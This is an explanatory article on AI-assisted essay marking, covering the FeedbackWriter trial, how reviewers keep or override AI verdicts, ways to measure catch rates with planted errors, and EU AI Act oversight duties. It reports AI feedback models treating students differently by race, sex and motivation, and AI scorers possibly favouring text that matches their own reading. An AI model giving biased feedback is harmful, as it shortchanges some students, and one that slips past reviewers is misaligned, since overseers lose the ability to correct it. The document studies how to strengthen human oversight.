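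### An AI scored the essays

GPT-4o scored the essays using the same procedure that produces FeedbackWriter's judgments. Lu and colleagues used these scores instead of the teaching assistants' grades because the grades varied widely between markers and those for first drafts were provisional.

They checked the scorer against the expert's verdicts on 60 essays, 30 from each assignment, or 2,100 judgments in all:

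| Model | Agreement with the expert | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% |

Recall for a verdict is how often the model gave that verdict when the expert did. The small differences between the models suggest that replacing GPT-4o with either of the other two would not have changed the scores much. With only one expert, we can't tell how many of the remaining disagreements were the models' mistakes and how many came from rubric items that people would also dispute.

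GPT-4o's scores differed from the expert's on about 5.4 items per essay, while the estimated benefit of FeedbackWriter was about two items. Scoring errors that GPT-4o shares with FeedbackWriter could inflate the scores of students who received its comments, though errors that affected both groups equally would not create a false benefit.

Suppose a student explains in her own words that shoppers treat the two milks as alternatives. The expert would accept this, but the model marks it as missing. With FeedbackWriter, the teaching assistant might send the suggested question, and the student might then add the phrase that the model counts as correct. The scorer would record an improvement, although the first draft was already right. With the comparison tool, nobody would send that question, so the same error would lower both the first and the final score and leave the gain unchanged.

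Lu and colleagues reasonably point out that the known bias of AI judges towards their own writing is less of a concern here, because students wrote the essays. But the model could still be biased towards essays revised to meet its own reading of the rubric, although the teaching assistants' corrections would have removed some of this bias. To settle this, human experts would need to mark final drafts from both groups without knowing which tool each student's teaching assistant had used.

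The test is useful here because people marked it without knowing which group a student was in. Its null result means that the evidence for the trial's main benefit depends on the AI scorer. The better revisions may still be real, since a student can improve an essay without learning much that carries over to a test.

### What the teaching assistants kept and changed

FeedbackWriter logged the marking of 703 first and final drafts. The teaching assistants inserted 3,141 AI comments, which made up 51% of the feedback they sent, and 1,348 of the instructors' stock comments. They wrote most of the rest themselves. They edited about 18% of the AI and stock comments (806) after inserting them.

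In interviews, teaching assistants explained many of these edits. When they thought an AI question was too vague, they added a clue, such as "it changes the type of good", or quoted the sentence the student needed to revise. One expanded a comment to say that the student had mentioned deadweight loss but not explained it. The assistants also shortened comments on simple checklist items because they thought busy students would skip long ones.

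The logs of corrected verdicts are less clear. Lu and colleagues report that teaching assistants kept 21,523 verdicts and corrected 2,747, which gives the 88.7% keep rate. But they also report an average of 2.83 flipped verdicts per essay, and

2.83 × 703 = 1,990,

which is about 750 fewer corrections. The kept and corrected verdicts also add up to 24,270, although the stated number of rubric items is 24,853. Teaching assistants changing their minds can't explain the first gap, because flipping a verdict back and forth would make the number of flips larger than the number of corrections. If 1,990 is the right total, they kept about 92% of the verdicts.

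The average also combines very different results from the two assignments. Teaching assistants flipped about 4.6 of the AI's verdicts per essay on the first and 0.7 on the second, or roughly 13% and 2% of the items. The AI may have made fewer errors on the second because its rubric was clearer, as Lu and colleagues believe, or the teaching assistants may have caught fewer of them. Different people also used FeedbackWriter on each assignment, because the groups swapped tools.

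Scores varied less between teaching assistants when they used FeedbackWriter. Some said it helped them apply the rubric more consistently. But markers who all follow the same AI will agree even when it is wrong, so the smaller variation doesn't show that they marked more accurately.

### What the highlights were for

The highlights helped the teaching assistants find evidence and, when they disagreed with the AI, work out why. They told Lu and colleagues that tidying a highlight was no use once they had found the relevant text and judged the item, which explains why they repositioned highlights only 11 times.

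The highlights may have been more valuable when teaching assistants disagreed with the AI. One said that a disagreement "let me think about it more to see if the student did meet it". Others realised they had misread the rubric, or flagged an unclear item for the instructor. A highlight could therefore help reviewers correct the AI's mistakes or their own.

The logs record only corrections to the AI, because FeedbackWriter doesn't ask reviewers to enter their own judgment before seeing the AI's. If a reviewer planned to answer "missing" but accepted the AI's "met" after reading the highlighted sentence, the log would show only that the reviewer kept the AI's verdict. The logs can't show how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind, or whether the change was an improvement.

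### Whether the AI should be too strict

Several teaching assistants preferred a strict AI because they worried about overlooking a wrong "met" judgment. One said of a lenient AI, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

Strictness works well when the AI has found the student's attempt but judged it too harshly, because the highlight takes the reviewer to the sentence and she can see that it meets the item. It works less well when the AI has overlooked the sentence, because there may be nothing to highlight and she has to search the essay.

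A stricter AI also produces more "missing" verdicts to check. Suppose an essay lacks 17 of the 35 points and the AI makes five mistakes. If all five are lenient, it marks 12 points "missing". If all five are strict, it marks 22. The reviewer doesn't know which verdicts are wrong, so the strict AI gives her ten more "missing" verdicts to check. That may be manageable if she has just read the whole essay. If she relies on the highlights to avoid reading it, a strict AI could save her little time or lead her to pass on its mistakes.

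A student can at least notice a wrong "missing", and can object when asked about something she has already explained. If she receives no comment, she has no reason to object. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues that is consistent with this. When an automatic grader accepted wrong answers, students were less likely to suspect a mistake, and their learning suffered. When it rejected right answers, only some students' learning suffered. On a final draft, however, a wrong "missing" can lower a student's mark.

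The teaching assistants also said that FeedbackWriter's AI was stricter than they were. Their impression could be misleading, because reviewers will mostly remember the strict errors if lenient ones are hard to notice. The expert check gives little sign that the AI strongly favored strictness or leniency. The average essay scores suggest that somewhat more than half the items were met. If so, an agreement of 84.6% and a recall of 85.6% imply that the AI was wrong on about one in six or seven of the items the expert considered met, and on a similar share of those the expert considered missing. The AI may have been strict compared with the teaching assistants but not with the expert.

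It therefore seems better to set strictness item by item. Lu and colleagues report that instructors wanted exact terms for definitions but more flexibility for analysis. For the almond-milk item, a strict AI would catch an answer that says only "substitutes", and the reviewer could see the problem from its highlight. False "missing" verdicts would be a bigger problem for an item that students can satisfy in many ways, anywhere in the essay.

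### Which part of the system helped

The trial can't show how much the links contributed, because FeedbackWriter gave teaching assistants AI-selected passages, verdicts and drafted comments together, while the comparison tool gave them none of these. Some teaching assistants would need a version with the same verdicts and comments but no highlights to separate the effect of the links. Lu and colleagues also had no group whose feedback came directly from the AI, so they couldn't measure how much the human review added.

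A second course trial suggests that drafted comments can have a large effect on their own. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied a machine learning course at Princeton with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants had to grade every answer, but written comments were optional and had been rare. After they graded an answer, the software randomly showed them either a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini model or no draft.

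Teaching assistants wrote comments on roughly 32% of answers when they had a draft and 22% when they didn't. Experts compared 105 pairs of these comments and preferred the one from the group with drafts in 62% of pairs, the other in 4%, and neither in the rest. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the comment was more specific. Some of the additional feedback in Michigan could therefore have come from the drafts, with or without highlights.

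The Princeton drafts didn't save time either. Teaching assistants spent about 11 seconds longer per answer at the feedback stage when they had a draft, partly because they commented more often. Several said they found it hard to put a known problem into words, and the drafts helped them start. But one said it took longer to "proof-read the template" and make sure the issue it identified was real.

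Their interest also faded. On the first homework, 60% of the comments written with a draft available used it. That share rose to 78% on the second, then fell to 43% and 34% on the next two. One teaching assistant stopped reading the drafts towards the end of the semester to get the grading done. The Michigan trial covered only two assignments, and each teaching assistant used FeedbackWriter for just one of them, so it can't show whether careful checking would last.

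After reading the draft, the Princeton teaching assistants said they would have lowered the grade on 3.9% of answers, or about 55 of 1,410. Several described errors they had missed until they read the draft. This is some evidence that a second opinion can help a reviewer who has already committed to a judgment, although a few of those 55 changes of mind could have come from convincing but wrong drafts.

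### How teachers revise drafted comments

In everyday use, teachers seem to send most AI-drafted comments unchanged. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 AI-drafted comments from 117 teachers' use of Tutoria, a platform for grading short written answers. The data came from earlier experiments and ordinary classes, including high-school chemistry in Brazil and introductory computer science.

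On Tutoria, the teacher first marks an answer or parts of it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The AI then drafts a comment based on that judgment, and the teacher can send, edit or rewrite it. The edits therefore mostly show what teachers thought of the comments, not whether they caught wrong AI verdicts.

Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft. Half changed fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the tenth who edited most often changed about two-thirds or more. Some who never edited may have seen very few drafts. The average was 11.5 drafts per teacher, but the standard deviation was 39.6, so a small number of teachers must have handled far more than the rest.

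Teachers were more likely to edit longer drafts. The drafts they edited averaged 48 words before editing and 41 after, compared with 42 for the others. Teachers usually kept most of the meaning, but the share of these drafts that gave explanations or strategies rather than just a correction fell from 60% to 48%. Borchers and colleagues suggest that teachers were mostly compressing the text. However, the explanation a teacher removes may be the part a struggling student needs.

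Some edits did correct the substance. One teacher replaced a draft that congratulated the student with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another still told the student the answer was correct but replaced the AI's explanation and encouragement with a warning about possible plagiarism.

Borchers and colleagues also tried to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Their best model had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it had a 75% chance of rating a randomly chosen edited draft as more likely to be edited than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 0.77, and more complex models were not reliably better than a simple one. The models had no access to the student's answer or the teacher's circumstances, both of which probably matter.

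A system could use such predictions to direct teachers to the drafts they are most likely to change. That might save effort, but it wouldn't necessarily help them catch errors. A model trained on past edits would learn to flag wordy drafts and would tend to miss the concise but wrong comments that teachers have usually sent unchanged.

Teachers and other users may leave even more unchanged when the AI assigns the marks. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports that on Studitory, a study platform, users overrode the AI's mark on 92 of 3,166 answers, or 2.9%. Nobody recorded a reason for any override. The paper notes that users may have agreed with the other marks or simply not revised them.

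### What students think

Lu and colleagues did not survey the students in the Michigan course. The students knew their teaching assistants used an AI tool, but not which comments came from it. At Princeton, students rated feedback written with and without AI drafts almost identically, at 3.48 and 3.47 out of 5, and those interviewed generally couldn't tell the two apart.

Students may react differently when they know that an AI has graded them. Orgill and colleagues randomly divided 155 students in an introductory computing course into two groups. Both groups explained short pieces of code in plain English and received grades and feedback from GPT-4. One group also learned how the grader worked, how many real student answers the researchers had tested it on, and how accurate it had been.

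The informed group agreed more strongly that the grading was accurate, averaging 0.90 compared with 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they were no more willing to have the AI grade their exams, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.84. The accuracy result is also fairly weak, because Orgill and colleagues compared the groups on nine questions and only the difference on accuracy reached the usual threshold for significance. They had also told the informed group that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so the students may partly have been repeating what they had read.

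This kind of transparency describes the grader's general record but doesn't show the basis for one student's grade, such as which sentence lost a mark. In both groups, more than a quarter of those who described a bad experience or said they had none called the grader too strict. Others accepted it for practice but wanted a person to check real grades.

Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, gave 27 programming students an AI assessment of a project that a teaching assistant had already graded, then surveyed them. While 57% found the AI's feedback clearer, 60% thought the teaching assistant's was fairer and 55% trusted it more. One student said the AI's grading felt fairer because it pointed to examples in the code when taking off points. Another said it had marked many features as missing when they were there. Linking judgments to the student's work could provide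 such examples, but when the AI says a feature is missing, there may be no passage to link to.

Students may also care whether a person has read their work. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), the one student participant accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading and criteria, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading. One teacher expected students to discount feedback simply because AI was involved, and a single student's view can't settle that disagreement. Quoting a student's sentence in a comment doesn't prove that a teacher read it, because an AI can add the quotation too.

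## Measuring whether the review catches errors

Lu and colleagues report that the Michigan teaching assistants found it straightforward to detect and correct the AI's mistakes in FeedbackWriter. But the assistants could judge this only by the mistakes they noticed. To learn how many they missed, a course needs correct answers from a source other than the review.

### Why a high keep rate proves little

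Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, 154 of them wrong, and reviewers override 113. The errors that remain depend on which verdicts they override:

| Where the overrides fall | Errors caught | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong verdicts | 113 (73%) | 0 | 41 |
| At random | 17 (11%) | 96 | 232 |
| All on right verdicts | 0 | 113 | 267 |

In every row, reviewers keep 88.7% of the verdicts and override the other 113. If they choose which verdicts to override at random, they leave more wrong verdicts than the AI produced by itself. At least 57 of the overrides must correct errors for the review to reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

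The example is only illustrative because its rates come from different samples. The error rate is how often GPT-4o disagreed with one expert on 60 essays, and the override rate comes from the teaching assistants' marking of 703 drafts.

The share of AI comments that reviewers adopt is no better a measure of whether they catch errors. Lu and colleagues found that students' revisions improved more when teaching assistants adopted more of the AI's suggestions. But the teaching assistants chose which suggestions to adopt, and an essay with many gaps probably attracts more suggestions and has more room to improve.

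### Catch rate, false overrides and bias

Two rates describe the review much better:

catch rate H = wrong verdicts overridden ÷ all wrong verdicts

false-override rate F = right verdicts overridden ÷ all right verdicts.

If e is the share of AI verdicts that are wrong, then

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F.

The software's log supplies only the override rate, and many combinations of e, H and F produce the same one.

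A reviewer can raise her catch rate just by overriding more often. Signal detection theory, which grew out of problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates her ability to tell wrong verdicts from right ones (sensitivity) from her general readiness to override (bias):

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer overrides right and wrong verdicts equally often. A positive bias means she is reluctant to override.

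Take a hypothetical reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overrides 5% of right verdicts. Her sensitivity is 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90, and her bias is −½ × (0.253 − 1.645) = 0.70. Here she is beside a colleague who overrides more readily, with both reviewing the same 1,000 verdicts:

| Measure | Reluctant reviewer | Ready reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-override rate | 5% | 15% |
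| Sensitivity | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Bias | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Wrong verdicts at the end | 104 | 158 |

The two reviewers are about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The second reviewer catches many more errors, but she also changes so many right verdicts to wrong ones that she leaves slightly more wrong verdicts than the AI did. Course staff might still prefer her if they think missing a student's mistake is much worse than querying a correct answer.

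The formulas give all three groups in the CSIRO experiment a sensitivity between 1.8 and 2.0, based on approximate rates, but the bias is 1.15 with the AI explanation and 0.35 with the full article. The explanation seems mainly to have made people reluctant to reject an answer.

The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns ten errors caught out of ten into 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. Calculating the rates separately for "met" and "missing" is also useful, since the Michigan assistants found one kind of mistake much easier to correct than the other.

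### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld argue that researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean two things. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether each decision matches the right answer, so accepting a wrong verdict always counts as a failure. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following the AI was sensible given what the person could know at the time, even if the AI turned out to be wrong.

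Suppose that on a simple rubric item the AI is wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer working alone is wrong 10% of the time, and nothing on the screen helps her spot the AI's errors. If she accepts 100 of the AI's verdicts, about three will be wrong, compared with about ten if she replaces them all with her own. Accepting every verdict is therefore the better strategy, even though her catch rate is zero. On the quartile question in the Munich exam, the model was wrong almost half the time, so accepting every verdict would be a poor strategy there, even in cases where the verdict was right.

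If a reviewer can settle an item in a few seconds by reading the linked sentence from the student's work, they no longer have a good reason to accept the AI's verdict without checking it.

A course needs the outcome measures to find out whether review protects students. The strategy view is fairer to reviewers and can reveal a badly designed job. But if the best a reviewer can do on some item is accept every verdict, her approval of that item adds no protection. Fok and Weld likewise think it naive to call oversight meaningful when explanations have only led people to trust the AI blindly.

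### A test that a course could run

A course with a system like FeedbackWriter could measure its review as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of reviewed essays.
2. Have two experienced markers judge the rubric items independently, without seeing the AI's verdicts or the reviewers' decisions. They then discuss their disagreements and set aside any item they can't settle.
3. In other essays, plant errors of known kinds among the AI's verdicts.
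4. Show the evidence links in half of each reviewer's essays, chosen at random, and hide them in the other half. Keep the verdicts and comments the same.
5. Log every override and the time spent, and correct any planted errors that remain before students see the feedback.
6. Calculate both rates for each kind of error and each rubric item.

The blind marking has to include verdicts that reviewers kept, because those contain the errors they missed. In the example of 1,000 verdicts, reviewers kept 887. A random sample of 200 of these would include about 9 wrong verdicts if every override had replaced a wrong verdict, and about 31 if reviewers had chosen which verdicts to override at random. A fairly small sample can therefore distinguish a good review from a useless one, although a course that samples whole essays will need a larger one, since errors within one essay often share a cause.

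Mistakes by the second markers can make the review look much less effective than it is. Suppose the AI gets 154 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and the markers are wrong on 5% of items, independently of the AI. They would label 42 correct verdicts as wrong and 8 wrong verdicts as correct. A perfect reviewer, who overrode exactly the 154 wrong verdicts, would seem to have caught only 146 of 189 errors, or 78%. This is why step 2 uses two markers and leaves out disputed items.

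Planted errors avoid this problem, because the course knows the right answer in advance. They should resemble the mistakes that the model makes in practice, with a link and a comment to match. On the almond-milk item, they might look like this:

| Kind of error | What the essay contains | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Misread passage | A denial that the two milks are substitutes | "Met", linked to the denial |
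| Overlooked passage | A full explanation in the fifth paragraph | "Missing", linked only to a vague remark in the first |
| Misapplied criterion | The word "substitutes" alone | "Met", linked to that sentence |
| Bad comment | The word "substitutes" alone | "Missing", with a comment that gives the answer away |

The last kind leaves the verdict right, so it needs its own count.

Links could make reviewers more likely to notice a misapplied criterion but less likely to notice an overlooked passage. An average over all four kinds of error could therefore show no effect even if both effects were large.

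Planting too many errors would also distort the result, because reviewers who keep finding obvious mistakes will start checking more closely. One planted error per essay is probably safe, since FeedbackWriter's model already disagreed with the expert on about five items per essay. Reviewers should know that the course sometimes plants errors, but not where. The Michigan assistants' training, which included practice in grading to a common standard, would be a natural time to tell them.

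Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake somebody thought of, so the blind marking is there to find the rest.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the course wants to tell a catch rate of 60% without links from one of 80% with them. The usual formula for the number of planted errors in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8,

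n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04 = 78.4.

The course therefore needs 79 planted errors with links and 79 without. With only 20 in each condition, a difference between 12 and 16 caught could easily be due to chance.

The formula treats every error as independent, but a careful reviewer will catch most of hers and a hurried one will miss most. If each reviewer sees m errors, and ρ is the correlation between the results for any two of them, the number required grows by a factor of

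1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 15 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. The course would need 190 errors in each condition, or about 13 reviewers with links and 13 without. Michigan had 11 reviewers in total. Planting more errors per reviewer would not solve this, because with five or six reviewers in each group, even an unlimited number of errors would be equivalent to only about 55 independent ones.

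If every reviewer works in both conditions, lasting differences between reviewers don't affect the comparison. Eleven assistants, each given eight planted errors per condition, would provide 88 errors in each condition. With one error per essay, each assistant would need 16 essays, or about half of an average Michigan section.

Comparing the two conditions for every rubric item would take 35 × 158 = 5,530 planted errors, far more than one course could use. A more realistic plan is to group similar items, such as those that one sentence can settle, and to report plain counts for individual items. These counts are useful because an overall catch rate can hide an item where review is failing. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 errors on one item and 2 of 20 on another, the overall rate is still 77%.

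### Telling reviewers where the AI goes wrong

The same blind marking shows how often the AI errs on each item, which reviewers can use while they work. The most useful figure is how often a given verdict on a given item is wrong, which can differ greatly from the AI's overall error rate.

Suppose that 80 of 100 students satisfy an easy item, and the AI misjudges 15% of the essays that satisfy it and 15% of those that don't:

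| AI verdict | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Met" | 68 | 3 | 4% |
| "Missing" | 17 | 12 | 41% |

A reviewer who knew only that the AI was 85% accurate would trust its "missing" verdicts far too much. A note next to the verdict could read, "'Missing' was wrong in 12 of 29 essays checked, usually because the student explained the idea without using the term." She would then also know to look for such explanations in the essay.

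Such notes should show counts, because small samples can be misleading. If markers have checked six verdicts and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 39%. Until there are more checks, it is better to display "too few checks to say". The counts should restart whenever the course changes the model or rewrites the item. They must come from the blind marking, not from reviewers' overrides.

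To test whether the notes calibrate reviewers' trust, the course could ask reviewers how many of the next 20 "missing" verdicts on an item they expect to be wrong, then compare their guesses with the blind marking. It should also check how the notes affect reviewers' decisions. A note that only makes reviewers suspicious will raise both the catch rate and the false-override rate, while a useful note will raise sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong verdicts from correct ones.

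These notes are worth testing separately, alongside links. Fok and Weld report that most of the papers they reviewed found explanations no better than simpler aids, such as showing the AI's accuracy or confidence, at helping a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

### Patterns that no single essay can reveal

Even a perfect check of each essay would miss some faults in AI feedback. The Hechinger Report describes an example from a Stanford University study, *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) by Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky. The researchers asked four AI models for feedback on 600 argumentative essays by middle school students, about compulsory community service and whether aliens had built a hill on Mars. They then submitted each essay 12 more times with different details about the student, such as race, sex, motivation or learning disability.

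All four models changed their feedback on the same essays in consistent ways when the description of the student changed. They gave more praise and encouragement to students described as Black. They corrected grammar more often for students described as Hispanic or as English learners, and commented more on argument and evidence for students described as white. They addressed girls more affectionately, with remarks such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Students described as unmotivated received upbeat encouragement, while those described as high-achieving received more direct criticism.

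The researchers worry that some students would get less of the criticism that helps writers improve. Tan recommends that teachers review the feedback before passing it on. That would catch a patronising comment, but probably not the pattern across students, because each comment could be accurate, kind and linked to the right sentence. The differences were hard to notice in any single piece of feedback and became clear only across hundreds of essays.

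Suppose a model comments on the argument in 50% of essays from one group of students and 40% from another. A teaching assistant with 16 students from each group would see about eight such comments from the first group and six from the second, a difference that is easy to miss. Detecting it reliably, by the same standards as for the planted errors, would take about 385 essays from each group.

Resubmitting the same essay with a different description of the student is a stronger test, because differences between students' essays can't explain the result. A course could run this test on its own model before term and compare the verdicts and the kinds of comment. The course should also withhold personal details the model doesn't need. Teachers are unlikely to state a student's race in a prompt, but learning platforms often hold information such as language status and past achievement. Removing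 that information may not be enough, since a model can sometimes infer a student's background from the writing.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), a system that evaluates work counting towards a final grade is high-risk, while one that only helps students improve is not. A system is also high-risk if a teacher later uses its progress reports to decide grades.

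By that reading, a European course that used FeedbackWriter as Michigan did would probably be using a high-risk system, because Michigan's teaching assistants relied on the verdicts to assign scores as well as to write feedback. Having a person approve each verdict would not change this because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft, although the rules for high-risk systems require it. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

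The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A university that builds its own marking tool would normally be both, under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main duties come from the European Commission's text of Article 14 and its text of Article 26. The last column is one interpretation of what they could involve in marking:

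| Responsible | Duty | In marking |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively | Links to the student's text, beside the rubric item |
| Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits | Error counts for each item |
| Provider | Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | Training with planted errors |
| Provider | Enable them to disregard or reverse an output | A verdict that the reviewer can flip |
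| Deployer | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Enough paid time to check 35 verdicts an essay |
| Deployer | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Regular blind marking |
| Deployer | Inform people when the system helps make decisions about them | A notice to students |

The duty on automation bias concerns awareness rather than results. A provider might try to meet it with a warning on the login page, but a reviewer could read the warning and still miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the duty will be to enforce. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum catch rate, but a university would struggle to show that its oversight was effective without measuring something like a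 catch rate.

None of the duties in the table applied to these systems in December 2026. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. It also reports that most of the technical standards for helping developers comply were still unfinished.

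Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without further obligations until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some state universities, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same deadline.

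The amendment also affects bias checks like the Stanford one. Cuatrecasas describes a new Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A course that attaches invented descriptions to essays needs no sensitive data about real students. However, that method only shows how a label changes a model's feedback. Some audits may need the exception to check whether real students from different groups receive different feedback.

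Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, already have to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. The amended Act requires no particular level of knowledge, but practice on essays with planted errors would be a sensible way to train teaching assistants who review AI verdicts.
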